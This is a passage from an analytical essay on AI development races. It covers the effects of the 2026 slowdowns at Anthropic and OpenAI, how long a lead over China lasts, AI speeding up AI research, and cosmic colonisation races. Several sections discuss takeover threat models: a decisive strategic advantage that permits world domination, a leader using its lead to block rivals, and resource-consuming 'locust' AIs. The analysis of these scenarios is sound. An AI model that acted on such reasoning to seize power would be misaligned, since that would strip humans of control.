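Hornstein reported in September, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, that the pledges had unsettled some startups, though nobody has published a figure for lost business. These customers could not avoid a slower pace by switching among the largest US laboratories, because the heads of all of them had endorsed it, but they could turn to open models. In August, Cloutier and colleagues had judged that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and other tasks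 behind Anthropic's revenue growth.

Rivals' releases don't yet show a clear effect either. Raschka's gap of 93 days in December is shorter than Mozilla's 4.4 months in September, but the two figures come from different tests, so they are weak evidence that open models gained ground during the slowdowns. A new release on either side can also change the gap abruptly.

Anthropic's flotation is the most striking sign that restraint need not ruin a company, but it is limited evidence. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Investors bought them ten weeks after Amodei had called for slower progress, but he did not disclose the training delay until 11 days after trading began, so the offering can't show how investors felt about the delay.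 They may also have bought the shares because they expected Anthropic to keep moving fast. Its revenue had passed $11.5 billion in the second quarter, before anyone promised to slow down, and Mowshowitz took the company's share filing to mean that it would not slow down on its own.

OpenAI's experience is equally hard to interpret. Altman said in September that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which looks like a sacrifice. But its investors were already unhappy. 刘 reported in August that OpenAI's revenue had grown 18% between the first and second quarters, and that some shareholders had hoped the company would do more to catch up with Anthropic. That growth came before the pauses, so caution can't have caused the disappointment. Some internet users suspected instead that disappointment had led to the caution, and that laboratories might start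 to blame safety for disappointing training runs.

It is also too early for the main disadvantages to appear. Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon, and that the pause would affect later ones. Even without the delay, Anthropic's next model would have been in its first stage of training at the end of 2026, so customers would not have had it yet.

More importantly, the two companies slowed down within four months of each other, so each may have lost weeks to the other and then gained them back. The events of 2026 come nowhere near testing whether caution survives competition. That would require tracking whether a cautious company kept both its market share and its restraint over years of competition with a close rival that wasn't cautious.

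### How much delay safety needs

In his second essay, Amodei says that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and he rarely mentions international coordination. Lifland's main objection to this plan is that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, and the US lead over China is "nowhere near that long". He doesn't think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI.

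If he is right, no choice of pace can solve the problem. A developer with a 12-month lead could stay ahead for five years at 80% of its rival's pace, but it would still make four years of progress in that time. If dangerous AI was only two years away at full speed, the developer would reach it after two and a half. Even by using up its whole lead, it could delay reaching dangerous AI by at most one year.

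Amodei's own figures are only slightly more encouraging. He hopes for an extra year or two, but estimates that US models are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic argues in its May paper that the lead could be 12–24 months with tighter controls on chip exports and measures to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. That would be just about enough for Amodei, but less than Lifland thinks necessary.

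However, a longer lead may add less safety than its length suggests. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so a policy that doubled both would leave the leader no safer. Export controls might increase enmity, since they are meant to hold China back. Anthropic, by contrast, expects a large lead to improve the prospects for cooperation on safety. The model treats enmity as fixed, so it can't show whether a larger lead would raise or lower it.

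Amodei and Lifland also have different goals. In his September essay, Amodei claims only that a year or two would "greatly reduce" the risk, which could be true even if high confidence takes much longer. A government that would accept a moderate risk to stay ahead of China could find Amodei's plan sufficient, while one that wanted near certainty would need other measures besides the lead.

For Lifland, that means a deal with China. He wants an early pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious. A three-month pause would use up between a quarter and a half of a 6–12 month lead. If it persuaded China to slow down to the same pace, f would equal one, and the rest of the lead would last as long as the deal did, however slowly both sides moved. If China kept racing, the United States would have less of its lead left for caution later. Berkowitz saw no sign in September that anyone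 in China was having a similar change of heart.

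## Whether an early lead becomes permanent

In the arithmetic of leads, each developer advances at a steady pace. That could change if AI helps to build its successors, because the developer with the best models would also improve them fastest. A head start of a few months might then grow until no rival could catch up. Whether this happens depends on how much a developer's existing capabilities speed up its further progress, and on how much rivals can learn from the leader.

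### Growth that feeds on itself

Let x be a developer's capability (earlier it was the cautious share), and suppose for now that developers don't copy or obstruct each other. If capability grows in proportion to itself, so that dx/dt = gx, growth is exponential, and the ratio of two developers' capabilities stays constant if they have the same growth rate g. One that starts 11% ahead is still 11% ahead when both have grown a thousandfold.

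Now suppose that dx/dt = x². The percentage growth rate is then x itself, so the more capable developer also grows faster in percentage terms. From a starting value x<sub>0</sub>, the solution is

x(t) = x<sub>0</sub> / (1 − x<sub>0</sub>t)

The table follows a leader that starts at 1 and a follower that starts at 0.9.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
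| 0.9 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.3 | 12 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 8.9 | 112 |

At time 1 the formula gives the leader infinite capability, so in reality something, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, would have to slow it down before then. More generally, if dx/dt = x<sup>a</sup>, the ratio widens when a is above 1 and shrinks towards 1 when a is below 1.

The lead in time, however, never changes, because the follower grows just as the leader did, only later. The leader reaches 10 at time 0.9 and the follower at 1.01. The leader reaches 1,000 at 0.999 and the follower at 1.11. The delay is 0.11 in both cases, or about 41 days if one unit of time is a year. A leader with 100 times its rival's capability can therefore halt for 41 days before the rival catches up, the same as when it was 11% ahead.

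If growth stopped at a ceiling of 1,000, the follower would reach it 41 days after the leader, ending the lead. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use its brief superiority to stop the follower from catching up, or to take something it could keep afterwards.

### The speed of AI research in 2026

The most detailed evidence on how AI affects AI research comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was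 responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate depends on the method, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses and falling to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. But Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

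If the pace doubles once and then stays constant, growth is still exponential, with a larger g. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump in capability with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models that METR saw rule this out. Those models make a lasting change of pace more likely, but they don't show that the pace will keep rising, as faster-than-exponential growth would require.

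Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what the doubling implies. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. Capability grows through more computing power and better methods. If better methods had supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress, they would have to arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, research speeds up only as the square root of labour, so Cotra estimates that AI would have had to multiply researchers' labour by roughly 4 to 9. Researchers have also used up the easier discoveries faster, which raises Cotra's estimate for today to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally put the multiple at about 12.

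The same assumptions give a condition for a widening ratio. Suppose that AI multiplies research labour in proportion to its capability x, while computing power for experiments stays fixed. The growth rate then rises with √x. Suppose also that discoveries get harder as capability rises, which divides the growth rate by x<sup>b</sup>. Together these give

dx/dt ∝ x<sup>1.5 − b</sup>

The leader's ratio grows if b is below 0.5 and shrinks if b is above 0.5. One year of acceleration at one company isn't enough to determine b, and Cotra calls superintelligence within a year only the "naive extrapolation" of what happens if the acceleration compounds.

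Experiments on AI agents that work alone suggest that full automation was still some way off in October. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the agents had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, although they ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is compatible with METR's result, since an assistant can speed up researchers a great deal without being able to replace them.

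By contrast, Google DeepMind's safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. But on 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed between the two statements, or they may use different standards. Neither gives a figure comparable with METR's.

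### What a faster leader does to its lead

METR compared Anthropic only with Anthropic's own past, and Google's report covered only Google. Neither assessment shows how fast OpenAI or the Chinese laboratories are speeding up, which determines what happens to a lead. Suppose a developer is three months ahead when its pace rises to 1.9 times its previous rate and stays there.

| What the rival does | Lead a year later |
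|---|---|
| Keeps its old pace | About 14 months |
| Speeds up three months later, when its own models become good enough | 3 months |
| Speeds up on the same day, for example with tools that anyone can rent | About 1.6 months |

The same acceleration can more than quadruple a lead or cut it nearly in half. With METR's wider speed-up range of 1.3 to 3, the lead in the first row could be from about 7 to 27 months.

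Outsiders also can't easily fill the gap from public information. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. If forecasters misjudged Anthropic before METR went in, they may now be overestimating or underestimating its rivals.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other areas large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination, whether or not the holder uses it. Many people who expect AI to improve gradually doubt that anyone could gain such an advantage, because a single project would seemingly have to out-invent the rest of the world.

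In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued that even gradual progress could give a single AI project a decisive lead. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between three years and about four months would give the same advantage. A project could get ahead even if it made only a small share of all discoveries, because it could use whatever others published and keep its own discoveries secret.

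Kokotajlo later found that in this argument he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. If a leader has 50 secret results and its follower makes 100 discoveries a year, the lead is six months. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the same 50 results give a lead of only 18 days, and the leader needs ten times as many secret results to stay six months ahead. That is hard if most progress comes from ideas that both sides share. Kokotajlo still thought that a short lead could be decisive, but he no longer thought his argument showed how a project could keep one.

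Amodei's estimate that the US leads China by 6–12 months lies within Kokotajlo's range. But that range applies only once technology as a whole, including weapons, is advancing as fast as it would in an industrial revolution at ten times the original speed. Twice the previous progress on well-specified AI tasks is far short of that.

Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, has examined a less violent route, in which one country outgrows the rest of the world without conquering anybody. Faster-than-exponential growth makes this conceivable. Suppose one country starts at size 1 and three others at size 0.9, and all grow by the x² rule. The leader starts with 27% of the total. At time 0.94 it has grown to 18 and each of the others to 6, so it holds half the total, and its share is rising quickly. If all four grew exponentially at the same rate, the leader's share would stay at 27%.

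The result depends on the other three growing separately. If they pooled their knowledge and resources so completely that they grew as one economy, they would start at 2.7. By time 0.3 they would have reached 14, and the leader only 1.4. A leader that keeps its discoveries to itself also gives up whatever others would have traded for them, and an AI project needs much from the rest of the economy, including chips and power plants. So under the x² rule, the largest group that works together has the advantage, and that group need not be the most advanced country.

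### What helps followers catch up

Copying limits a lead even when the leader is permanently faster. Suppose that a leader gains m months of progress on its follower every month, while the follower learns enough from it to close a fraction c of the gap. The gap stops growing when the two effects balance, at

gap = m / c

A leader moving at 1.9 times its follower's pace extends its lead by 0.9 months of progress each month. If the follower closes 10% of the gap each month by copying, the gap settles at nine months, and at 20% it settles at four and a half. The leader stays ahead, but the ratio between the two no longer grows without limit.

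Secrecy lowers c, but history suggests that it delays rivals by years at best. Britain tried to stop exports of its early industrial machinery, but spies and entrepreneurs took the designs abroad. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Four years is much longer than any lead in AI today, so even a project that leaks might stay ahead long enough to matter.

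Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could learn a lot from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR's assessors found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions protect Anthropic's lead, but they leave everyone else with a poorer understanding of the danger. The published conclusion may still help rivals a little, since they can learn from it that using AI to speed up research is worth the money.

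Falling costs help followers in a narrower way. If the cost of building a model with a given capability halves every year, a developer that waits three years pays an eighth of what the leader paid. The leader has moved on by then, but the follower still reaches whatever level of capability is dangerous, so a cautious leader can't keep that capability to itself for long merely by staying ahead.

Evidence from ordinary business is mixed. Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery's *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) describes the advantages of both leading and following. A pioneer can learn by doing, acquire scarce assets before anyone else and win customers who find it hard to switch. Followers can avoid the pioneer's mistakes, spend less on research and exploit a change in technology that the pioneer is slow to adopt.

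Early studies found that pioneers tended to have larger market shares, but they relied on data from surviving firms. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used historical records that also covered failed firms. They found that almost half of pioneers failed, and that the companies that led during a market's early growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. But none of the products in such studies could help invent its own successor, so the studies are better evidence about whether AI companies can keep customers than about whether one could gain a decisive advantage.

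### A reason for restraint and a reason to rush

A leader with a decisive advantage could stop advancing and spend years on safety while preventing others from overtaking it. Kokotajlo suggested that a project with well-aligned AI might decline to take over the world and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects. This would be one way to reach Bostrom's singleton.

Even a leader that falls short of this can choose when to use its lead. In the x² example, growing from 1 to 2 takes half a year, but growing from 10 to 1,000 takes only 36 days. A 41-day halt would lengthen the first stage by less than a quarter but more than double the second. If the greatest dangers come late and safety research needs calendar time, the leader should save its lead for that period. But this plan looks the same as racing until the last few weeks, and rivals have only the leader's promise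 that it will then slow down.

The hope of a permanent lead also makes it harder for anyone else to wait. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for a US race to superintelligence rests on assumptions that undermine it. These are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their survival first. If both are true, a state that sees its rival about to win has reason to attack first. According to the paper, a race would heighten three dangers: war between great powers, loss of control of the AI, and the undermining of liberal democracy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on that paper, warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

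Companies can act on the same hope. According to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*, Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, described the industry's trillion-dollar spending as a bet on AI that improves itself and admitted that present revenue can't justify it. A company that has made such a bet stands to lose much more from a pause than its current sales.

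Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers joint restraint to racing alone but fears being the only one to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would race whatever the other did. The hypothetical payoffs below illustrate how much trust is needed.

| Payoff to a state that | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 4 | 0 |
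| Races | 3 | 2 |

If q is the probability that the other state holds back, restraint is worth 4q and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so restraint is the better choice only when q is above two-thirds. If racing while the other state holds back were worth 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would make restraint the better choice. The optimistic conclusion of *The Manhattan Trap* therefore depends on states fearing the dangers of a race more than they value winning it.

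The table gives a state that holds back alone zero because it assumes that the other state gains a decisive advantage and the first loses everything. If the first state could catch up later by copying, and holding back alone were therefore worth 1.5, restraint would be the better choice whenever q was above one-third. A state that believes a lead is permanent therefore needs twice as much trust to hold back, even if the belief is false.

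## Competition for unclaimed space

On Earth, a group that falls behind can copy the leader, trade with it or keep what it already owns. Beyond the solar system, as far as anyone knows, nobody owns anything. If the first arrivals can keep what they find, a small difference in speed could decide who gets most of the universe. Groups that spend time or resources on anything except expansion might then end up with nothing.

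The economist Robin Hanson worked out this argument in detail in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He was partly trying to explain why astronomers see no aliens, but he thought the analysis might also apply to our descendants and to companies that colonise "spaces of possible concepts and designs".

### How a frontier selects for speed

Hanson imagined a civilisation spreading across nearly empty space between "oases", such as stars, where resources are concentrated. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which then launches seeds of its own. Many of them fail on the way, and the survivors repeat the cycle. His main assumptions were:

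- Nobody can enforce property rights at an oasis that nobody has reached, so the first seed to land there gets it.
- Colonists want different things, or their wants can change, and each colony is free to act on them.
- Technology has stopped improving, and everyone has the same technology.
- The process has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

Suppose that each colony at the front produces, on average, more than one surviving successor. It could then launch its seeds a little earlier, or send them a little further, and still replace itself. A lineage that did this would pull ahead and become the new front. This can continue until each colony leaves exactly one successor, however many seeds it launches. The lineages at the front are therefore those that achieve the highest possible value of

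speed = distance per hop / (years of growth + years of flight)

while only just replacing themselves.

In an example with invented numbers, a colony can launch (t/100)<sup>5</sup> seeds after t years. The seeds fly at half the speed of light, and about 39% of those still in flight fail in each light-year.

| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives | Speed of the lineage |
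|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 4.1 light-years | 2.6% of light speed |
| 272 | 148 | 10 light-years | 3.4% of light speed |
| 500 | 3,125 | 16.1 light-years | 3.0% of light speed |

The lineage that launches after 272 years leads, whatever its members would have preferred to do with their star. If a colony kept half its resources for other purposes and launched 74 seeds, its lineage would spread 13% more slowly and fall more than 4,000 years behind over 1,000 light-years.

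The fastest strategy still involves some waiting, because a colony that launches too early lacks the resources for enough seeds. Hanson showed that, under fairly general conditions, colonists at the front don't launch until growth at their oasis has begun to slow. If our descendants followed the same strategy, they would not leave the solar system in earnest while their economy was still speeding up.

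Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists use up whatever supports rapid growth and ignore the rest. Those who fall behind try to catch up, so few stay to build lasting civilisations. A region that colonists crossed long ago could therefore look empty and unused, as our part of the galaxy does. He suggested that astronomers look for a distant front of new activity and for a local shortage of the resources that would support the fastest growth.

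He also admitted that he had barely considered slower waves of colonists with different preferences, which could live on what the first wave left behind. A second wave from the same origin, moving at 79% of the first wave's speed, would have covered about half as much space at any given time. A slower, more careful civilisation might survive this way, although it would get only what earlier colonists didn't want.

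### Coordination before the frontier escapes

Competition selects for speed only if competitors can't stop one another. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 chapter about our descendants a million years from now, Hanson argued that the outcome depends on how well those descendants coordinate during one crucial era. If a strong central government kept all colonists to nearly the same goals for a million years, they could expand as slowly as they liked.

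The crucial era begins when competitive colonisation of other stars first becomes possible. While the economy near Earth is still growing and innovating rapidly, it can send better ships after anyone who breaks the rules. Suppose rule-breakers leave at 90% of the speed of light and the authorities take ten years to respond. A ship travelling at 99% would catch them in another 100 years. But if technology has stopped improving and both ships travel at 90%, the pursuer never catches up. Once enough colonists with different goals are far enough away, threats and rewards from the centre no longer work.

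*"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018) tries to explain why we see no aliens in such a large and old universe. It compares expansion to the tragedy of the commons and argues that one bad actor is enough to ruin the equilibrium, and that there is no way to prevent such actors from appearing at interstellar scale. Hanson's account is more hopeful, since everyone starts within reach of the same authorities.

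In a passage that Hanson quotes, the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that selection would instead favour restraint, because aggressive civilisations destroy themselves with their own weapons and only peaceful ones last long enough to spread. This is the private risk of the race model on a much larger scale. But they acknowledged that the peaceful attitude would have to extend, "with very high precision", to every state and individual. If self-destruction removed 99.9% of expansionists, the remaining 0.1% would still have an empty galaxy to expand into.

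Another objection is that expansion may not be worth the cost. *Against the Empire* (2008) argues that the costs of past colonisation on Earth seem to have outweighed the benefits, and that conquering occupied sites in space would cost far more than settling empty ones. This might persuade a civilisation to stay at home. As Hanson pointed out, a group may be happy to lose the race because winning costs too much, but the frontier will then belong to groups that expanded anyway.

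Hanson gave his 2008 assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants. He wrote that the approach needs goals that stay stable across generations, enough variety among colonists, and enough generations for selection to work.

### Expanding first and exercising restraint later

In 2012, Carl Shulman argued that a civilisation could keep its values without falling behind. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to expand at about the same time. The "Locusts" care only about spreading as fast as possible, while the "Eudaimonians" want to fill the universe with rich and happy lives. He proposed that the Eudaimonians travel at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then spend resources on what they value. Assadi knows of no earlier argument of this kind.

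The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions about what to do at the end. A probe that can copy itself already needs a huge amount of software, maps and technical knowledge, and Shulman thought the extra instructions might add only a billionth to it. They could even be just an order to obey later messages. Because data would make up only part of the probe's mass, he suggested the instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind, or about four days' travel. These figures are illustrative, not engineering estimates.

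We can work out how much territory such a lag would cost. Assume that both sides travel at almost the speed of light and that the first to arrive keeps each destination. At great distances, the slower side's share is roughly

share = ½ × (1 − lag / separation)

where the separation is the distance between the two home stars. The slower side still wins the destinations that are sufficiently closer to its own home, but once its lag exceeds the separation it wins none. The table assumes that the civilisations started 10 light-years apart.

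| Handicap of the slower side | Lag after 10 billion light-years | Share of destinations at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| Slower by one part in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | 49.95% |
| Slower by one part in 10 billion | 1 light-year | 45% |
| Slower by one part in a billion | 10 light-years | None |
| Same speed, but starts a year late | 1 light-year | 45% |

Random events such as collisions with dust would make these results less clear-cut, and would probably matter more than a lag of a few days. Still, the table shows how much Shulman's argument depends on the handicap being tiny. If it were a thousand times larger, the Eudaimonians would lose everything at that distance.

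The argument also depends on the reachable universe being finite. If unclaimed resources extended forever in every direction, even a handicap of one part in a trillion would be fatal, since the lag would reach 10 light-years after 10 trillion light-years. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away faster than any probe could follow. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) puts the limit at about 15 billion light-years. At that distance the lag would be only 0.015 light-years, so the unclaimed territory would run out before selection could act on the difference.

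Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to burn some resources for speed too, because this would give them more to use later. As the universe filled up and less unclaimed space remained, they could burn less, and they would have no reason to burn the last stars they reached.

Hanson replied that the plan could work for a civilisation that controlled a large part of the initial frontier. It would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first, and use its territory for other purposes only when that territory was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He added that this "does require a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Accurate copying would then help preserve the probe's self-control. Assadi is less sure that people would give up consumption now for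 benefits so far in the future.

Hanson described a milder version of this plan in his 2008 chapter. A colony could send out most of its seeds and leave behind a few settlers, who would give up on the race. In the example with launches after 272 years, a lineage whose colonies each kept back 1% of their resources would be only 0.2% slower. It would fall less than 2 light-years behind over 1,000 light-years, but nearly 190 behind over 100,000. Selection works only weakly against such settlers, and Hanson thought they would turn the regions behind the front from "dead and empty to lively and full".

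According to Hanson, the settlers' share of these regions depends on how much of the frontier their ancestors held and how often those ancestors left anyone behind. Suppose a patient group and an expansionist group each hold half the frontier, but the patient group leaves settlers at 10% of its oases and the expansionist group at 1%. Patient settlers would then outnumber expansionist ones ten to one. A patient group could therefore end up with most of the developed territory if it was fast enough to stay on the frontier while the territory was being claimed.

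### How much a race would burn

The number of hops matters as much as the size of the handicap. With hops of 10 light-years, crossing 100,000 light-years takes 10,000 generations. If patient lineages leave 0.1% fewer successors than expansionist ones in each generation, the ratio of patient to expansionist lineages falls by a factor of about 22,000. If probes can cross in two hops, the ratio falls by only 0.2%.

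Sandberg contrasts Hanson's short hops with a plan that he and Stuart Armstrong published in 2013. A civilisation would send probes directly to every reachable galaxy, and those probes would send others to the stars within each one. The plan would use a small fraction of a single solar system's resources and involve very few generations of probes, so selection would have little opportunity to remove patience or any other trait.

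Sandberg also calculated how much speed costs. If a civilisation turns a fraction f of its available mass into probes and converts the rest entirely into energy to launch them, the probes' speed is

v = c × √(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. The table applies this formula to a journey of 100,000 light-years. It leaves out the fuel needed to stop.

| Speed | Mass used per kilogram of probe | Arrival after a beam of light |
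|---|---|---|
| 90% of light speed | 2.3 kg | 11,100 years |
| 99% | 7.1 kg | 1,010 years |
| 99.9% | 22 kg | 100 years |
| 99.99% | 71 kg | 10 years |

From 99% of the speed of light upwards, each extra nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) takes about three times as much energy as the one before and saves about a tenth as many years. Dust and radiation also make very high speeds dangerous. Sandberg calculated that the mass of one solar system could send thousands of tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe at about 96% of the speed of light. He concluded that powering the expansion would use only a tiny fraction of the resources it could reach.

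A serious problem with the wildfire comparison is that Hanson never estimated what fraction of all resources a race would burn. His models are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth. For example, colonists might use most of the starlight emitted during the race, which is a tiny fraction of all the light that stars will ever emit. One participant in an online discussion had thought Hanson was probably right, but after looking into the question put the chance that uncoordinated settlement would squander most of the galaxy's resources at about 30%.

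Sandberg found two exceptions. A civilisation might need vast numbers of spare probes if the journey was very dangerous. And once competitors have reached the highest practical speed, they may send ever more probes in the hope that one gets there first, which can use up any amount of resources.

Even if a race used up few resources, Sandberg did not think it safe to let settlement happen in just any form. Groups far enough apart cannot enforce agreements, so they would have to set ground rules before they lost contact. He also cited an argument that resources could be worth up to 10<sup>30</sup> times as much if their owners saved them for the very distant future. A conflict that led people to use them early could waste nearly all of that value.

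### Where copying an expansionist fails

Shulman's argument is an example of a more general idea from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a game theory proof that in some games the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could use it instead. In Christiano's version, if an AI system with bad aims has some way to gain influence, people with better aims and equally capable AI can use the same method, so bad aims give it no lasting advantage.

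Christiano presented this as an assumption that could fail. In the discussion that followed, he worried that people might hand their resources to a badly designed AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. A critic objected that people might not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, or to tell their own AI to do so.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this assumption in a 2025 talk about whether good values can survive competition. He separated several problems that people often treat as one. Humans will probably be unable to compete with advanced AI as workers, but human values could still direct the AI that does the work. Giving an AI good values may also be harder than giving it other values, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. Carlsmith was more interested in what remains once both problems are solved.

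One remaining problem is waste that everybody would prefer to avoid, as in an arms race. Agreements can help prevent it because all sides gain from them. The harder problem is a competitor whose values give it an advantage. Carlsmith's main example is again a "locust", which wants to consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake, so others can't persuade it to stop.

A simple model from another online discussion, extended here to include a locust, shows the difference. Two groups each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each can spend any share of what it owns, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to their spending. The table shows the results for a group that cares about how much it has left at the end. The locust always spends everything.

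| Situation | Group spends | Group wins of the second galaxy | Group ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups agree to split the second galaxy | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Rival has similar aims, but no agreement | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Rival is a locust, and the group matches it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rival is a locust, and the group spends what serves it best | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

If the group matches the locust's spending, it keeps its share of the new territory but uses up everything it had. It does better if it holds back, but the locust then takes 71% of the second galaxy and enters the next contest with more to spend. This model assumes that more spending always wins more territory. Sandberg's results suggest that this is roughly false for speed but could be true for the number of probes.

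Carlsmith listed other ways copying might fail. A group may refuse to lie or steal, or to use methods that cause suffering. It may have vulnerable people to protect. It may spend resources making sure its successors share its values, while a rival doesn't care what its successors want. Agents that think less carefully may also gain an advantage, even if they make mistakes by their own standards.

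Some of these are less worrying than they look. Carlsmith conceded that one can always invent values that would beat any given competitor, but that nobody may ever hold them. A ruthless group may also have weaknesses. He still concluded that the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition, at least from locusts, and that those limits would be dangerous because somebody would need the power to enforce them.

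One commenter on the talk was less worried, and thought it about 80% likely that whoever reached resources first could defend them with little effort. Leaving locusts completely unrestrained would then lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. This assumes that everything is lost if defence fails and nothing is lost if it works. But defence protects only what a group has already reached. If locusts reached half of all unclaimed resources first, the expected loss would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. The commenter acknowledged that a race to launch probes could harm people who wanted more time to think.

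### Patience is easier to keep than slowness

An AI developer can use Shulman's plan if its restraint applies to how it uses its gains. A company could reinvest all its revenue, keep up with its fastest rival and promise to spend its eventual wealth on the public. It would have to postpone consumption, but it wouldn't have to develop AI more slowly.

Copying an expansionist's pace doesn't work for a developer that is cautious because it takes time to test its systems or holds back dangerous ones. It would have to drop the tests, so it would keep its share only by giving up its caution. If the danger is a disaster that would harm everyone, copying the rival would also add to that danger.

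Shulman's handicap of one part in a trillion includes the burden of carrying good instructions, but not the work of finding out how to write them or checking that a probe will follow them. That work causes most of the delay for AI developers.

Over cosmic distances, competitors might have time to check their probes before anyone leaves. Sandberg points out that a faster ship can overtake one that left earlier. Over a billion light-years, waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the ship's speed by a billionth of the speed of light. Competitors might therefore all wait until their technology stopped improving.

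Waiting works only if a group still has the resources to compete when it launches. Sandberg finds that when two groups start from the same place with the same technology and can see each other's plans, the richer one wins every destination it wants. It uses its extra resources to send faster probes to the other group's destinations. Rival AI developers also start from the same place, so distance does not protect the slower one.

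Most of the contest could therefore take place before anyone leaves the solar system. According to a discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, anyone with industry that can build copies of itself would have to expand their economy as fast as possible or face a huge disadvantage. In his 2008 chapter, Hanson mentions that, if past accelerations are a guide, the economy might one day double every two weeks. At that rate, a group that paused for a year while its rival kept growing would fall behind by 26 doublings, a factor of about 67 million. By comparison, a one-year pause in the race between neighbouring stars would lose the group a tenth of its distant territory.

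In theory, a weaker group has one way to overtake a stronger one. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a destination 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. The group with the other 20% would take 361 years to get there directly. But if it first gathers resources from nearby stars, it can launch faster probes and arrive after 214 years. It has to spend between about 7 and 40 years gathering them. Sandberg notes that the richer group loses only by making a mistake, since it could have claimed the nearby stars first.

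A developer that keeps pace now and promises to be careful later also needs the self-control that Hanson asked for. A probe might follow a fixed instruction for billions of years, but a company's staff and investors change, and so do their reasons for wanting to be ahead. If Zarkesh's account of Anthropic is right, keeping up with rivals changed the company's goals within a few years.

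## Making expansion costly: agreements, penalties and defence

A developer that can't move faster than its rivals may still be able to change what they gain from speed. Outsiders or other developers can slow an unsafe developer, help safe ones speed up, or make a cautious party's holdings too hard to seize. The first two change the payoffs in the race model, so we can calculate how much each helps.

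### Why copying a rival is too weak a response

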